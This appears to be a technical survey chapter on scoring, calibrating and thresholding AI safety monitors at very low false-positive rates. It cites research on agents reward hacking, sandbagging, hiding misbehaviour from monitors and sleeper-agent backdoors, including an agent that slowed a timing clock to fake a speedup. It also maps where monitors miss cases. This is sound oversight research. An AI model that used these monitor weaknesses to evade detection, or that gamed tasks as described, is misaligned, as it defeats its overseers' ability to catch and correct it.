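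*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of this computation. It runs the model only twice on each calibration question and records whether the answers agree. Averaging these yes-or-no results over many questions with similar initial scores estimates how often the model repeats its answer. A predictor fitted to the results then needs only one run per new case, and nobody has to label any answers. However, agreement measures consistency, not correctness, so a monitor that misreads a certain kind of request the same way every time will get high confidence scores for its wrong answers.

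The fifth method is a probe on the monitor's own internal activity. Researchers call a language model that evaluates text a judge, and Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, take the list of numbers $h$ that represents the judge's internal state at the last token. From it they calculate a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$. They choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to predict whether the judge's verdict is correct. A probability that the verdict is correct needs the same conversion as stated confidence before it becomes a suspicion score. (The probes that Google DeepMind uses on Gemini read the model under watch instead.)

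| Method | Cost compared with a bare verdict | What the operator needs | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1.7 times | The text of the answer | 8 to 12 |
| Probability of the verdict token | The same | Token probabilities | Nearly continuous |
| Expected value over the digits | 1.7 times | Token probabilities | 630 to 2,227 |
| Agreement across four runs | 4 times | The text of the answers | 5 at most |
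| Probe on the judge | About one run, plus training | Internal activity and labelled verdicts | Nearly continuous |

The first four compute figures, and the counts of values for stated confidence and digits, come from Merdjanovska and colleagues. They used Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on four datasets of short texts. A monitor that reads a long agent transcript spends most of its computation on reading, so writing a number as well as a verdict should add much less than 70%.

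### What reasoning does to the verdict token

A monitor often writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. By then the reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the verdict token is almost certain. The uncertainty was in which reasoning the model would write. With $x$ for the transcript and $r$ for one possible chain of reasoning, the full probability is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

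Reading the verdict token's probability after a single chain of reasoning gives only the probability of that verdict given that chain. Suppose 30% of the chains a model might write about a transcript conclude that it is unsafe. The operator will see a probability of "unsafe" of about 99% in three runs out of ten and about 1% in the other seven. To get the 30% figure, the operator has to average over many runs, which is the agreement method again.

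Chegini and colleagues tracked how the verdict changed during reasoning by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the verdict. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. On average, the probability rose in the same way across all the harmless texts that the models ended up misclassifying.

Reasoning before answering damages the top of the ranking, where harmless cases with near-certain scores mix with the dangerous ones. Chegini and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama model to classify text as safe or unsafe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Across the models in the study, reasoning generally raised overall accuracy but lowered recall at that false-positive rate. Digit weighting has a similar problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the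 Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one score, so the expected value ends up close to the most likely score.

Reasoning can still help. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checked answers about COVID-19 against their source material, it caught 70.6% of the unsupported ones with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at 1% false positives. Averaging the two scores caught 79.2%, and across the datasets the average usually matched or beat the better of the two. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped, raising recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, although answering without reasoning remained better overall.

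These tests used short texts. If an agent builds a payload in small pieces, a monitor may be unable to recognise this without reasoning about how the pieces fit together. For agent transcripts, averaging a direct score and a reasoned one therefore seems a safer starting point than using a direct score alone.

### How many thresholds a score allows

On SST-2, a test of whether a text expresses positive or negative sentiment, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Weighting the digits by their probabilities gave 630 different values. Merdjanovska and colleagues found similar clustering with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the combinations that Sun and colleagues tested, stated confidence had a median of six levels, and 58% of cases typically shared the most common level. They counted a confident "yes" and an equally confident "no"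 as the same level, so a monitor might have up to twice as many levels.

The number of usable levels depends on the model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) has language models grade solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values.

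Suppose a monitor gives its top score of 95 to 60 of the 100 dangerous tasks in a day and to 0.2% of the harmless ones, or about 2,000 tasks. A threshold just below 95 flags about 2,060 tasks, and a threshold above 95 flags none. No threshold flags a number in between, so staff who can review only 200 alerts cannot set one that gives them 200. They could pick 200 of the 2,060 at random, but they would find only about 6 of the 60 dangerous tasks.

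A finer score solves the problem of tied scores only if the order within the tied group carries information. Sun and colleagues tried breaking ties with random noise in 18 combinations, and coverage did not improve in 17 of them. Digit weighting seems to add information. To reach 98% accuracy on the sentiment test using stated confidence, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to set aside the least confident 39.7% of answers, because the next lower threshold gave slightly under 98%. With digit weighting, they set aside only 28.1%.

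Averaging several runs also breaks ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per answer instead of using one reduced the share of prompts where the top answer tied with another from 99% to 29%, and the judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time, up from 48.4%. Sun and colleagues combined ten queries per case and typically got 228 distinct score levels, but when the model was already strong, the combined score often ranked cases worse than a single score stated by the model.

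Verdict probabilities can also tie if the operator rounds them. In the two models whose token probabilities Sun and colleagues could read, 65% to 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, and many became identical when rounded to four decimals. Storing the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(P(\text{unsafe})/P(\text{safe}))$, avoids this problem because it spreads out probabilities near 1. For example, 0.9999 and 0.999999 become 9.2 and 13.8.

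### What the calibration metrics measure

Most studies of whether to trust these scores report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the scores into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its cases in which the event occurred. In a monitor's terms, with $N$ cases in total and $n_m$ in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share dangerous in bin } m - \text{average score in bin } m\,\bigr|$$

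The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that only scores that match the true probabilities minimise the Brier score, whereas a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall average. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that such a constant prediction has a calibration error of exactly zero, although it doesn't distinguish between cases.

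Both metrics are averages over all cases, so the top 0.01% of scores has almost no influence on them. In a million tasks, that is 100 tasks. Three invented monitors, each facing 100 dangerous tasks in a million, show how little the metrics reveal:

| Monitor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every task 0.01% | 0 | 0.000100 |
| Gives 50% to 100 tasks, of which 50 are dangerous, and 0.005% to the rest | 0 | 0.000075 |
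| Gives 90% to 100 tasks, all of them harmless, and 0.01% to the rest | 0.00009 | 0.000181 |

The second monitor would be extremely useful, but the third would send reviewers only false alarms, with a stated certainty of 90%. Every number in the table is zero when rounded to three decimal places.

The usual calibration bins are also too wide for rare events. All scores below 10% go into the same bin, including the 0.1% at which a review becomes worthwhile in the $50,000 example, and overestimates and underestimates within that bin cancel out. Test sets are also too small to measure calibration at the very highest scores, since the top 0.01% of 10,000 cases is a single case.

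Even on ordinary data, a good ECE can mean very little. Merdjanovska and colleagues included random numbers as a baseline, which had a better average ECE (0.223) than stated confidence (0.235) or the probability of the answer token (0.283).

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

The clearest result in favour of stated confidence comes from Landesberg, who asked a judge model which of two answers was better, for 490 pairs. One method read the token probabilities of "A" and "B", and another asked the judge to state the probability that A was better. Averaged over five bins, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.12 for the stated probability and 0.27 for the token probability. In the top bin, token probabilities averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time; stated probabilities averaged 88%, and A was better 76% of the time. Landesberg suggests that asking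 for a probability makes the model consider its uncertainty, whereas asking only for a letter makes it commit to one answer.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for a monitor with a threshold. Relabelling the scores without changing their order can often fix the calibration afterwards, but it can't fix a bad ranking or separate tied cases. So at this stage, a score's calibration matters less than whether it ranks the dangerous cases at the very top.

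Chegini and colleagues tested that directly, with QwQ-32B on nine sets of safe and unsafe text. These are the average shares of unsafe texts that it caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the verdict | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. Chegini and colleagues attribute its weakness to ties. If more than 1% of harmless texts share the top value, any threshold that keeps false positives below 1% flags nothing. Stated confidence and token probabilities ordered the texts similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so a comparison over the whole range would have shown little of this weakness. With reasoning, the advantage of token probabilities almost disappeared, and stated confidence did better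 on three of the nine datasets.

Other comparisons gave different results. On the four classification datasets of Merdjanovska and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than token probability, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.623, and digit weighting reached 0.670. Matta and colleagues found both stated confidence (0.559) and token probability (0.596) nearly useless on 1,500 difficult factual questions, while agreement across 16 runs reached 0.825.

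Agreement may not work as well for monitors. A model that doesn't know the answer to an open question can give many different wrong answers, and their disagreement is a sign that it doesn't know. A monitor's verdict has only two possible values, so a model that misreads a harmless task can easily repeat its mistake. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured agreement across four runs with a fixed set of labels and found an AUROC of only 0.573.

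Studies disagree partly because of how researchers take the measurement. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each answer and its stated confidence, then read the token probability of that same answer after different prompts. They tested 20 settings, pairing five models with four question-answering datasets. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which method was better in 8 of the 20 settings.

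Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. Kim and Kang studied free-text answers, so the effect may be smaller for a verdict with two fixed labels. But a company that rewords its monitor's prompt should assume the ranking has changed until it retests. It can't rely on the developer's documentation either, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

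### Whether a probe does better

Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the token probability of the verdict, using the same prompt for both. Three open models solved mathematics problems from two datasets and then judged their own solutions. A reviewer who checked only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores would find more of the errors with the probe than with the token probability in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. In one combination, the two scores had no clear difference in AUROC, yet the reviewer would find 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with the probe.

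The probe did worse when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and used it on the other. This happened with every model and in both directions, but they also changed the models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause. It is also unclear whether the probe detects the truth or only what the judge believes, because the two usually match in the training data.

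Radharapu and colleagues compared the calibration of probes with that of stated confidence and repeated sampling, but not with that of token probabilities. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.131 on questions with checkable answers, against 0.025 for the probe. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of ten repeated runs. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the probes were not trained on, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes. For one smaller judge, its ECE was 0.007, against 0.190 for the probe.

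Radharapu and colleagues' explanation is that probes give cautious estimates, while stated confidence is always high, which happens to be right when the questions are easy. A probe trained on judges that are often wrong will predict mistakes at a similar rate elsewhere. For a monitor's probe, the base rate would change far more between training and use, because the training examples have to include enough dangerous cases to learn from, and real traffic contains hardly any.

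### How rare the tested events were

None of these comparisons used an event as rare as 1% of cases:

| Study | Event | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The positive class in a two-way choice | 62% to 66% |
| Chegini and colleagues | An unsafe text | About 14% to 63%, depending on the dataset |
| Landesberg | Answer A is better | Between 31% and 61% |
| Kim and Kang | A correct answer | Above 50% in half of the settings |
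| Merdjanovska and colleagues | A wrong answer | About 35% |
| Matta and colleagues | A correct answer | About 20% |
| Radharapu and colleagues | A correct choice between two answers | About 50% or more |
| Gulati and Wunder | A wrong answer | At most 22% where the probe gained most |

Several of these shares are estimates from other published figures. Accuracy $a$, for example, is an average of recall $r$ and the share of harmless cases left alone, $1-f$, weighted by how common each kind of case is. The share of unsafe texts is therefore

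$$\pi = \frac{(1-f)-a}{(1-f)-r}$$

For ToxicChat, one of the datasets that Chegini and colleagues used, that is $(0.933-0.926)/(0.933-0.884)$, or about 14%.

A test with many dangerous cases can still show how well a score ranks cases. But the strictest false-positive rate in any of these comparisons is 1%, which is 50 times the 0.02% limit in the example of 200 reviews a day. Recall can fall quickly as the limit tightens. With reasoning, the safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained caught 46.0% of unsafe texts at a 5% false-positive rate, 32.2% at 3% and 13.8% at 1%. Nobody has published a comparison of recall for stated confidence and token probabilities at 0.02%.

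On this evidence, an operator who can read token probabilities should start with the probability of the verdict token when the model answers without reasoning first, and also test averaging it with a score given after reasoning. If the prompt already asks for a number, the operator can weight the possible digits by their probabilities without extra model calls. A probe is worth trying once there are labelled cases from the monitor's own traffic. If the model's stated confidence is the only signal available, the operator can use that, preferably averaged over several runs.

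None of these scores can be trusted as a probability of danger in real traffic. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the cases are dangerous, its likelihood ratio is 9. In traffic where 1 task in 10,000 is dangerous, a task with that score has only about a 0.09% chance of being dangerous.

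## Comparing monitors at very low false-positive rates

A company usually has several candidate scores, made with different models, prompts and ways of extracting a number. If its staff can review 200 alerts from a million tasks, they will see only the 0.02% of tasks with the highest scores. AUROC, the usual summary of a monitor's quality, depends very little on how the monitor ranks tasks at that extreme.

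### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a monitor one false-positive rate and one recall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at zero on both axes, where the threshold is too high for the monitor to flag anything. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up each time the monitor flags another dangerous case and right each time it flags another harmless one. Random scores produce a diagonal line, on which recall equals the false-positive rate.

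Write $R(f)$ for the recall at false-positive rate $f$. AUROC is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

AUROC equals the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one. The harmless case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of harmless cases. If a share $f$ of harmless cases score above it, then $R(f)$ is the share of dangerous cases that do. The integral averages $R(f)$ over all those positions, so AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. A company limited to a false-positive rate of 0.02% uses one five-thousandth of that range.

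Two invented monitors show what can go wrong:

| False-positive rate | Recall of monitor A | Recall of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 40% | 55% |
| 10% | 95% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.940 for monitor A and 0.826 for monitor B. Monitor A gives nearly every dangerous task a fairly high score, but it gives some harmless tasks even higher ones. Monitor B catches half the dangerous tasks at a very low false-positive rate but ranks the rest poorly. On a day with a million tasks, 100 of them dangerous, a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 1,000 false alerts with either monitor. At that threshold, monitor A catches 5 of the dangerous tasks and monitor B catches 50.

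About 93% of monitor A's AUROC comes from false-positive rates above 10%, where staff would face at least 100,000 alerts a day. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful recall at low false-positive rates. If a monitor scored 1% of harmless cases above every dangerous case and the other 99% below every dangerous case, its AUROC would be 0.99, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be zero. In general, a monitor with an AUROC of $1-f$ or less can have zero recall at a false-positive rate of $f$. Ruling out zero recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% therefore requires an AUROC above 0.9999.

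### Measures for the low end

The simplest alternative is recall at a fixed false-positive rate set by the review budget. Monitor A overtakes monitor B at a rate of about 4%, so a company that needs 0.1% would pick the wrong monitor if it tested at 5%, a common choice.

Plotting monitors' ROC curves on logarithmic axes shows where they cross at very low false-positive rates. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide, all the false-positive rates below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same width running from 0.001% to 100%, the range from 0.001% to 0.1% takes up 4 centimetres. A logarithmic vertical axis also separates a recall of 1% from one of 0.1%.

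Partial AUROC is the average recall up to a maximum false-positive rate $\alpha$:

$$\text{pAUROC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} R(f)\,df$$

For false-positive rates up to 0.1%, monitor A's average recall is 2.5% and monitor B's is 25%. Up to 1%, the averages are 21% and 50%. Up to 10%, monitor A is ahead again, with 63% against 61%, because most of that range lies above the rate at which the two ROC curves cross. Partial AUROC is less sensitive to a few odd cases than recall at a single point, but it is useful only if the maximum false-positive rate is close to the real limit.

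The last option is to recalculate precision for the real base rate using Bayes' rule. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, monitor A has a precision of 0.5% and monitor B 4.8%. Precision and recall rank two monitors the same way when their false-positive rates are equal, so the calculation is most useful when a benchmark tested them at different rates. Precision should be reported with recall, because a monitor that flags only one blatant case a year can have perfect precision.

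### How privacy research changed its measures

Privacy researchers faced this problem earlier in their work on membership inference attacks. Such an attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argued that the field was using the wrong measures, such as AUROC and accuracy on a balanced test.

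Their main example is a simple attack that guesses an item was in the training data if the model makes little error on it. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 out. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where its guesses of membership should be most reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training pictures at all. It did well on the 1% of pictures with the largest errors, none of which were in the training data. A monitor could get a good AUROC in the same way, by recognising plainly harmless tasks, and still be useless to reviewers.

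The old measures also ranked attacks in the wrong order. An attack with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at low false-positive rates, where one with 53.5% accuracy did better. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting full ROC curves on logarithmic axes, with recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. They preferred this recall figure to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown.

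Later work followed this advice. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends comparing attacks using logarithmic ROC curves and recall at low fixed false-positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses recall at low false-positive rates and partial AUROC as its main measures and reports ordinary AUROC only as a supplement.

A proposal for alignment research recommends the same standard, with recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and a ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Results from Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears) show how much these measurements can add to AUROC. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99, but in the main test, recall fell from 97% at a 5% false-positive rate to 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%.

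Monitors have to meet the same strict false-positive rates as privacy attacks, but with far higher recall. A privacy attack with 1% recall can count as a success because reliably exposing even a handful of patients does real harm, whereas a monitor with 1% recall misses 99% of sabotage attempts.

### What 5% false positives means in practice

Some of the best data on monitors of agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains records of agents working on software and research tasks, with labels for two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended, and METR found 103 examples that occurred without prompting. Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly. METR found no severe natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to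 sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning. For comparison, people confirmed that 1,014 runs were harmless.

METR gave each monitor a transcript in chunks and asked for a rating from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

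A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept close to METR's original prompt to make the results comparable. At the same 5% rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. A company whose monitor sometimes refuses has to decide how to handle refusals, since sending them all to reviewers could use up the review budget.

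Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate flags about 500 of the 9,999 harmless tasks in every 10,000. That is about 500 false alerts per catch if the monitor catches nearly every dangerous task, and about 625 at 80% recall. At a million tasks a day, staff would receive about 50,000 false alerts daily, 250 times as many as they can review in the earlier example.

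The 5% rate made sense for METR because its researchers estimated that they could handle about that many false alerts during an evaluation, which means reading about 50 harmless transcripts for every 1,000 runs. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which tests whether monitors notice agents pursuing a hidden side task, uses the same rate. But a company with a limit of 0.02% can't use results at 5% to decide which monitor to buy, for the same reason that those results would mislead it about monitors A and B.

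Some evidence also suggests that these monitors would do much worse at a stricter threshold. METR found that they rarely used the middle of the 10-point scale, which produces large groups of tied scores. Some misses could have been caught only by a threshold that flagged every run. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a score of 0 to a run in which an agent, asked to make a program faster, replaced the clock that timed it with one running 1,000 times too slow. METR adds that its prompted examples are often obvious and that a capable agent might hide its behaviour better.

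Hall and Thompson conclude that current models aren't suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such estimates work only when misbehaviour is fairly common. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the real cases would raise the share of flagged tasks from 5% to 5.0075%.

### When a benchmark favours the wrong monitor

In *PreAct-Bench*, the ranking of monitors changes with the base rate. A monitor sees the opening steps of a plan, cut off before the first openly unethical step, and must predict whether the plan will end in wrongdoing. In one example, a professor sets up a seemingly fair grading process that will later allow secret changes to favoured students' marks. Every unethical plan has an ethical counterpart for the same task, so half the plans are harmless.

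On this balanced test, the open model Gemma3-27B beat GPT-5.4 on the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Gemma scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. *PreAct-Bench* then recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%:

| Model | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | False alerts per catch at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | About 1,600 |
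| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 27% | 89% | About 105 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | None observed |

The last column follows from the implied likelihood ratios. Gemma did best on the balanced test because it missed fewer plans, and its false-positive rate of about 14% barely lowered its score there. The 8% base rate comes from the share of malicious requests among user requests to chatbots, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as the closest available substitute for the rate of misbehaviour by models. *PreAct-Bench* considers a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. No model met both conditions overall, even at the 8% base rate, which is 800 times 1 in 10,000.

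A composite score can hide the same problem. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduces BELLS, a benchmark that compares specialised misuse detectors with general language models. General models from around the start of 2025, asked only to classify a prompt as harmful or benign, scored higher than the specialised products. Two of those products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some highly dangerous categories. Specialised detectors often flagged a prompt because it had the form of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe.

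The BELLS results are good evidence that general models recognise a wider range of harmful requests, but weak evidence about which monitor to use at a very low false-positive rate, because of how BELLS weights them. Half the score comes from recall, split equally between direct requests and jailbreaks, and half from avoiding false positives on ordinary harmless prompts. A monitor with 91% recall and a 1% false-positive rate therefore scores 95.0%, the same as one with 90% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, however, the first has a precision of 0.9% and the second 47%. The score also excludes borderline requests and harmless requests in jailbreak form because their labels are ambiguous, but these are likely to fill the top of a monitor's ranking in real traffic.

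Monitors that answer only yes or no are also hard to compare, because each gives a single point on the ROC curve. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests 22 models this way on 3,010 samples, half misbehaviour and half matching harmless versions. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. If staff can read only a random sample of the flags, the best monitor is the one with the highest likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive rate).

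A more sensitive monitor can still be worse if its likelihood ratio is lower. When *AutoMonitor-Bench* asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdict, misses fell from 15% to 7%, but false alarms rose from 36% to 58%, so the likelihood ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6. With Qwen3-14B, the same change reduced both kinds of error and raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.2. Neither monitor is close to usable for rare events. If 1 in 10,000 cases is dangerous, Gemini would produce about 4,200 false alerts for each dangerous case it caught, even with the original prompt.

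### How far below 1% the evidence goes

A few results reach lower rates. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Anthropic's misuse filters increased refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. If the added refusals are all false positives, there are about 38 of them for every dangerous request at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The 0.38-point increase is the most useful of the low figures because it comes from real traffic, although recall was measured in a separate test.

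GPT-5.4's perfect precision on *PreAct-Bench* means it made no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless plans. Such a record can prove little, as GPT-4o's results show. GPT-4o made no false alarms in academia, cybersecurity, law or daily life, with about 200 harmless plans in each, but in politics its precision at the 8% base rate was only 37%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13 of 200 harmless plans.

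*AutoMonitor-Bench* reports an even lower false-positive rate, 0.2%, on question-answering tasks for Qwen3-8B, a small model fine-tuned to detect insecure code. The model caught 44% of attempts to game those tasks. But the benchmark has only 438 harmless samples in the whole gaming category, so a 0.2% rate corresponds to about one false alarm. On coding tasks, the same model missed 90% of gaming attempts.

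The number of harmless cases sets a firm limit on such claims. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alerts in $n$ independent harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $f$, that chance has to be at most 5%, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

Measuring the rate takes many more cases than showing that it is below a limit. For a margin of error of about 20% either way, the test needs to produce nearly 100 false alerts:

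| False-positive rate | Harmless cases needed if there are no false alerts | Harmless cases needed to measure the rate within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 480,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

A claim of a 0.01% false-positive rate therefore requires at least 30,000 harmless cases, or about 47,000 if the monitor raises one false alert. BELLS has 330 ordinary harmless prompts, *PreAct-Bench* has about 1,000 harmless plans, METR's checked set has 1,014 runs, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* has 1,505 samples. None of these sets is large enough to establish a rate below 0.1%, even if the monitor raises no false alerts.

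METR also has 8,229 runs that it presumes harmless but has not checked, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled runs and so appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. Similar transcripts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR's 10,919 transcripts come from 86 families of related tasks, and a monitor that misreads one task may misread every attempt at it.

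Real traffic is a better source of harmless cases because nearly all of it is harmless. A company could run each candidate monitor on 100,000 tasks, set the threshold to flag a few dozen, and have people label only those. It can estimate the false-positive rate without labeling the rest. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is dangerous, the unlabeled tasks include at most about ten dangerous ones, too few to noticeably change the count of harmless tasks.

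Dangerous cases are harder to get in sufficient numbers. With 103 examples of reward hacking, a measured recall of 87% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 79% to 92%. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents, which gives it more cases. Running both monitors on the same dangerous cases also helps, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they disagree. Suppose one monitor catches ten cases that the other misses, and misses five that the other catches. Two equally good monitors that disagreed on 15 cases would split them at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

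## Setting the threshold from benign traffic

A company can set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate without any dangerous cases, because that rate depends only on how the monitor scores harmless cases, which are plentiful in ordinary traffic. But the company can't estimate recall from harmless cases.

### The procedure

Suppose a company wants alerts on at most 0.02% of harmless tasks, the limit from the example of 200 reviews a day. If it scores 50,000 harmless tasks and chooses a threshold that ten of them exceed, the threshold will be too low about half the time, because the sample is as likely to be less suspicious than normal traffic as more suspicious.

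*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, for each dataset, chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

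Their remedy is to move the threshold up the ranking by a margin that they can calculate exactly. For a monitor, the steps are:

1. Collect $m$ independent harmless units that played no part in training the monitor or choosing its prompt. These form the calibration set.
2. Score each unit. If the unit is a task, use the highest score of any action in it.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $T_1 \geq T_2 \geq \dots \geq T_m$.
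4. Choose a rank $r$ using the bound below, and make $T_r$ the threshold.
5. From then on, flag a unit only if its score is strictly above $T_r$.

### The bound on the true rate

Let $q$ be the true false-positive rate at this threshold, meaning the share of all future harmless units that score above $T_r$. It varies with the luck of the sample. If no scores tie, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

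$$q \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; m-r+1)$$

When the threshold is set at the $r$-th highest of $m$ harmless scores, the false positive rate averages $r/(m+1)$. This holds whatever the scores look like, because only their order matters. For any monitor, the share of harmless traffic that scores above a randomly drawn harmless example is uniform between 0 and 1. The false positive rate is the $r$-th smallest of $m$ such shares, so it follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(r, m+1-r)$ distribution, which has this average.

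The operator needs the chance that $q$ exceeds the limit $\alpha$. Let $c$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ calibration scores lie above $c$, so

$$P(q > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

The operator picks the largest $r$ that keeps this probability at or below an accepted risk $\delta$, often 5%. The strictest choice is $r=1$, which puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. It fails only if none of the $m$ scores lies above $c$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this at or below $\delta$ gives the smallest usable sample, by the same formula as for a test with no false alerts:

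$$m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With fewer units than this, even the highest score is not a safe enough threshold, and the method cannot certify one at all.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless units needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

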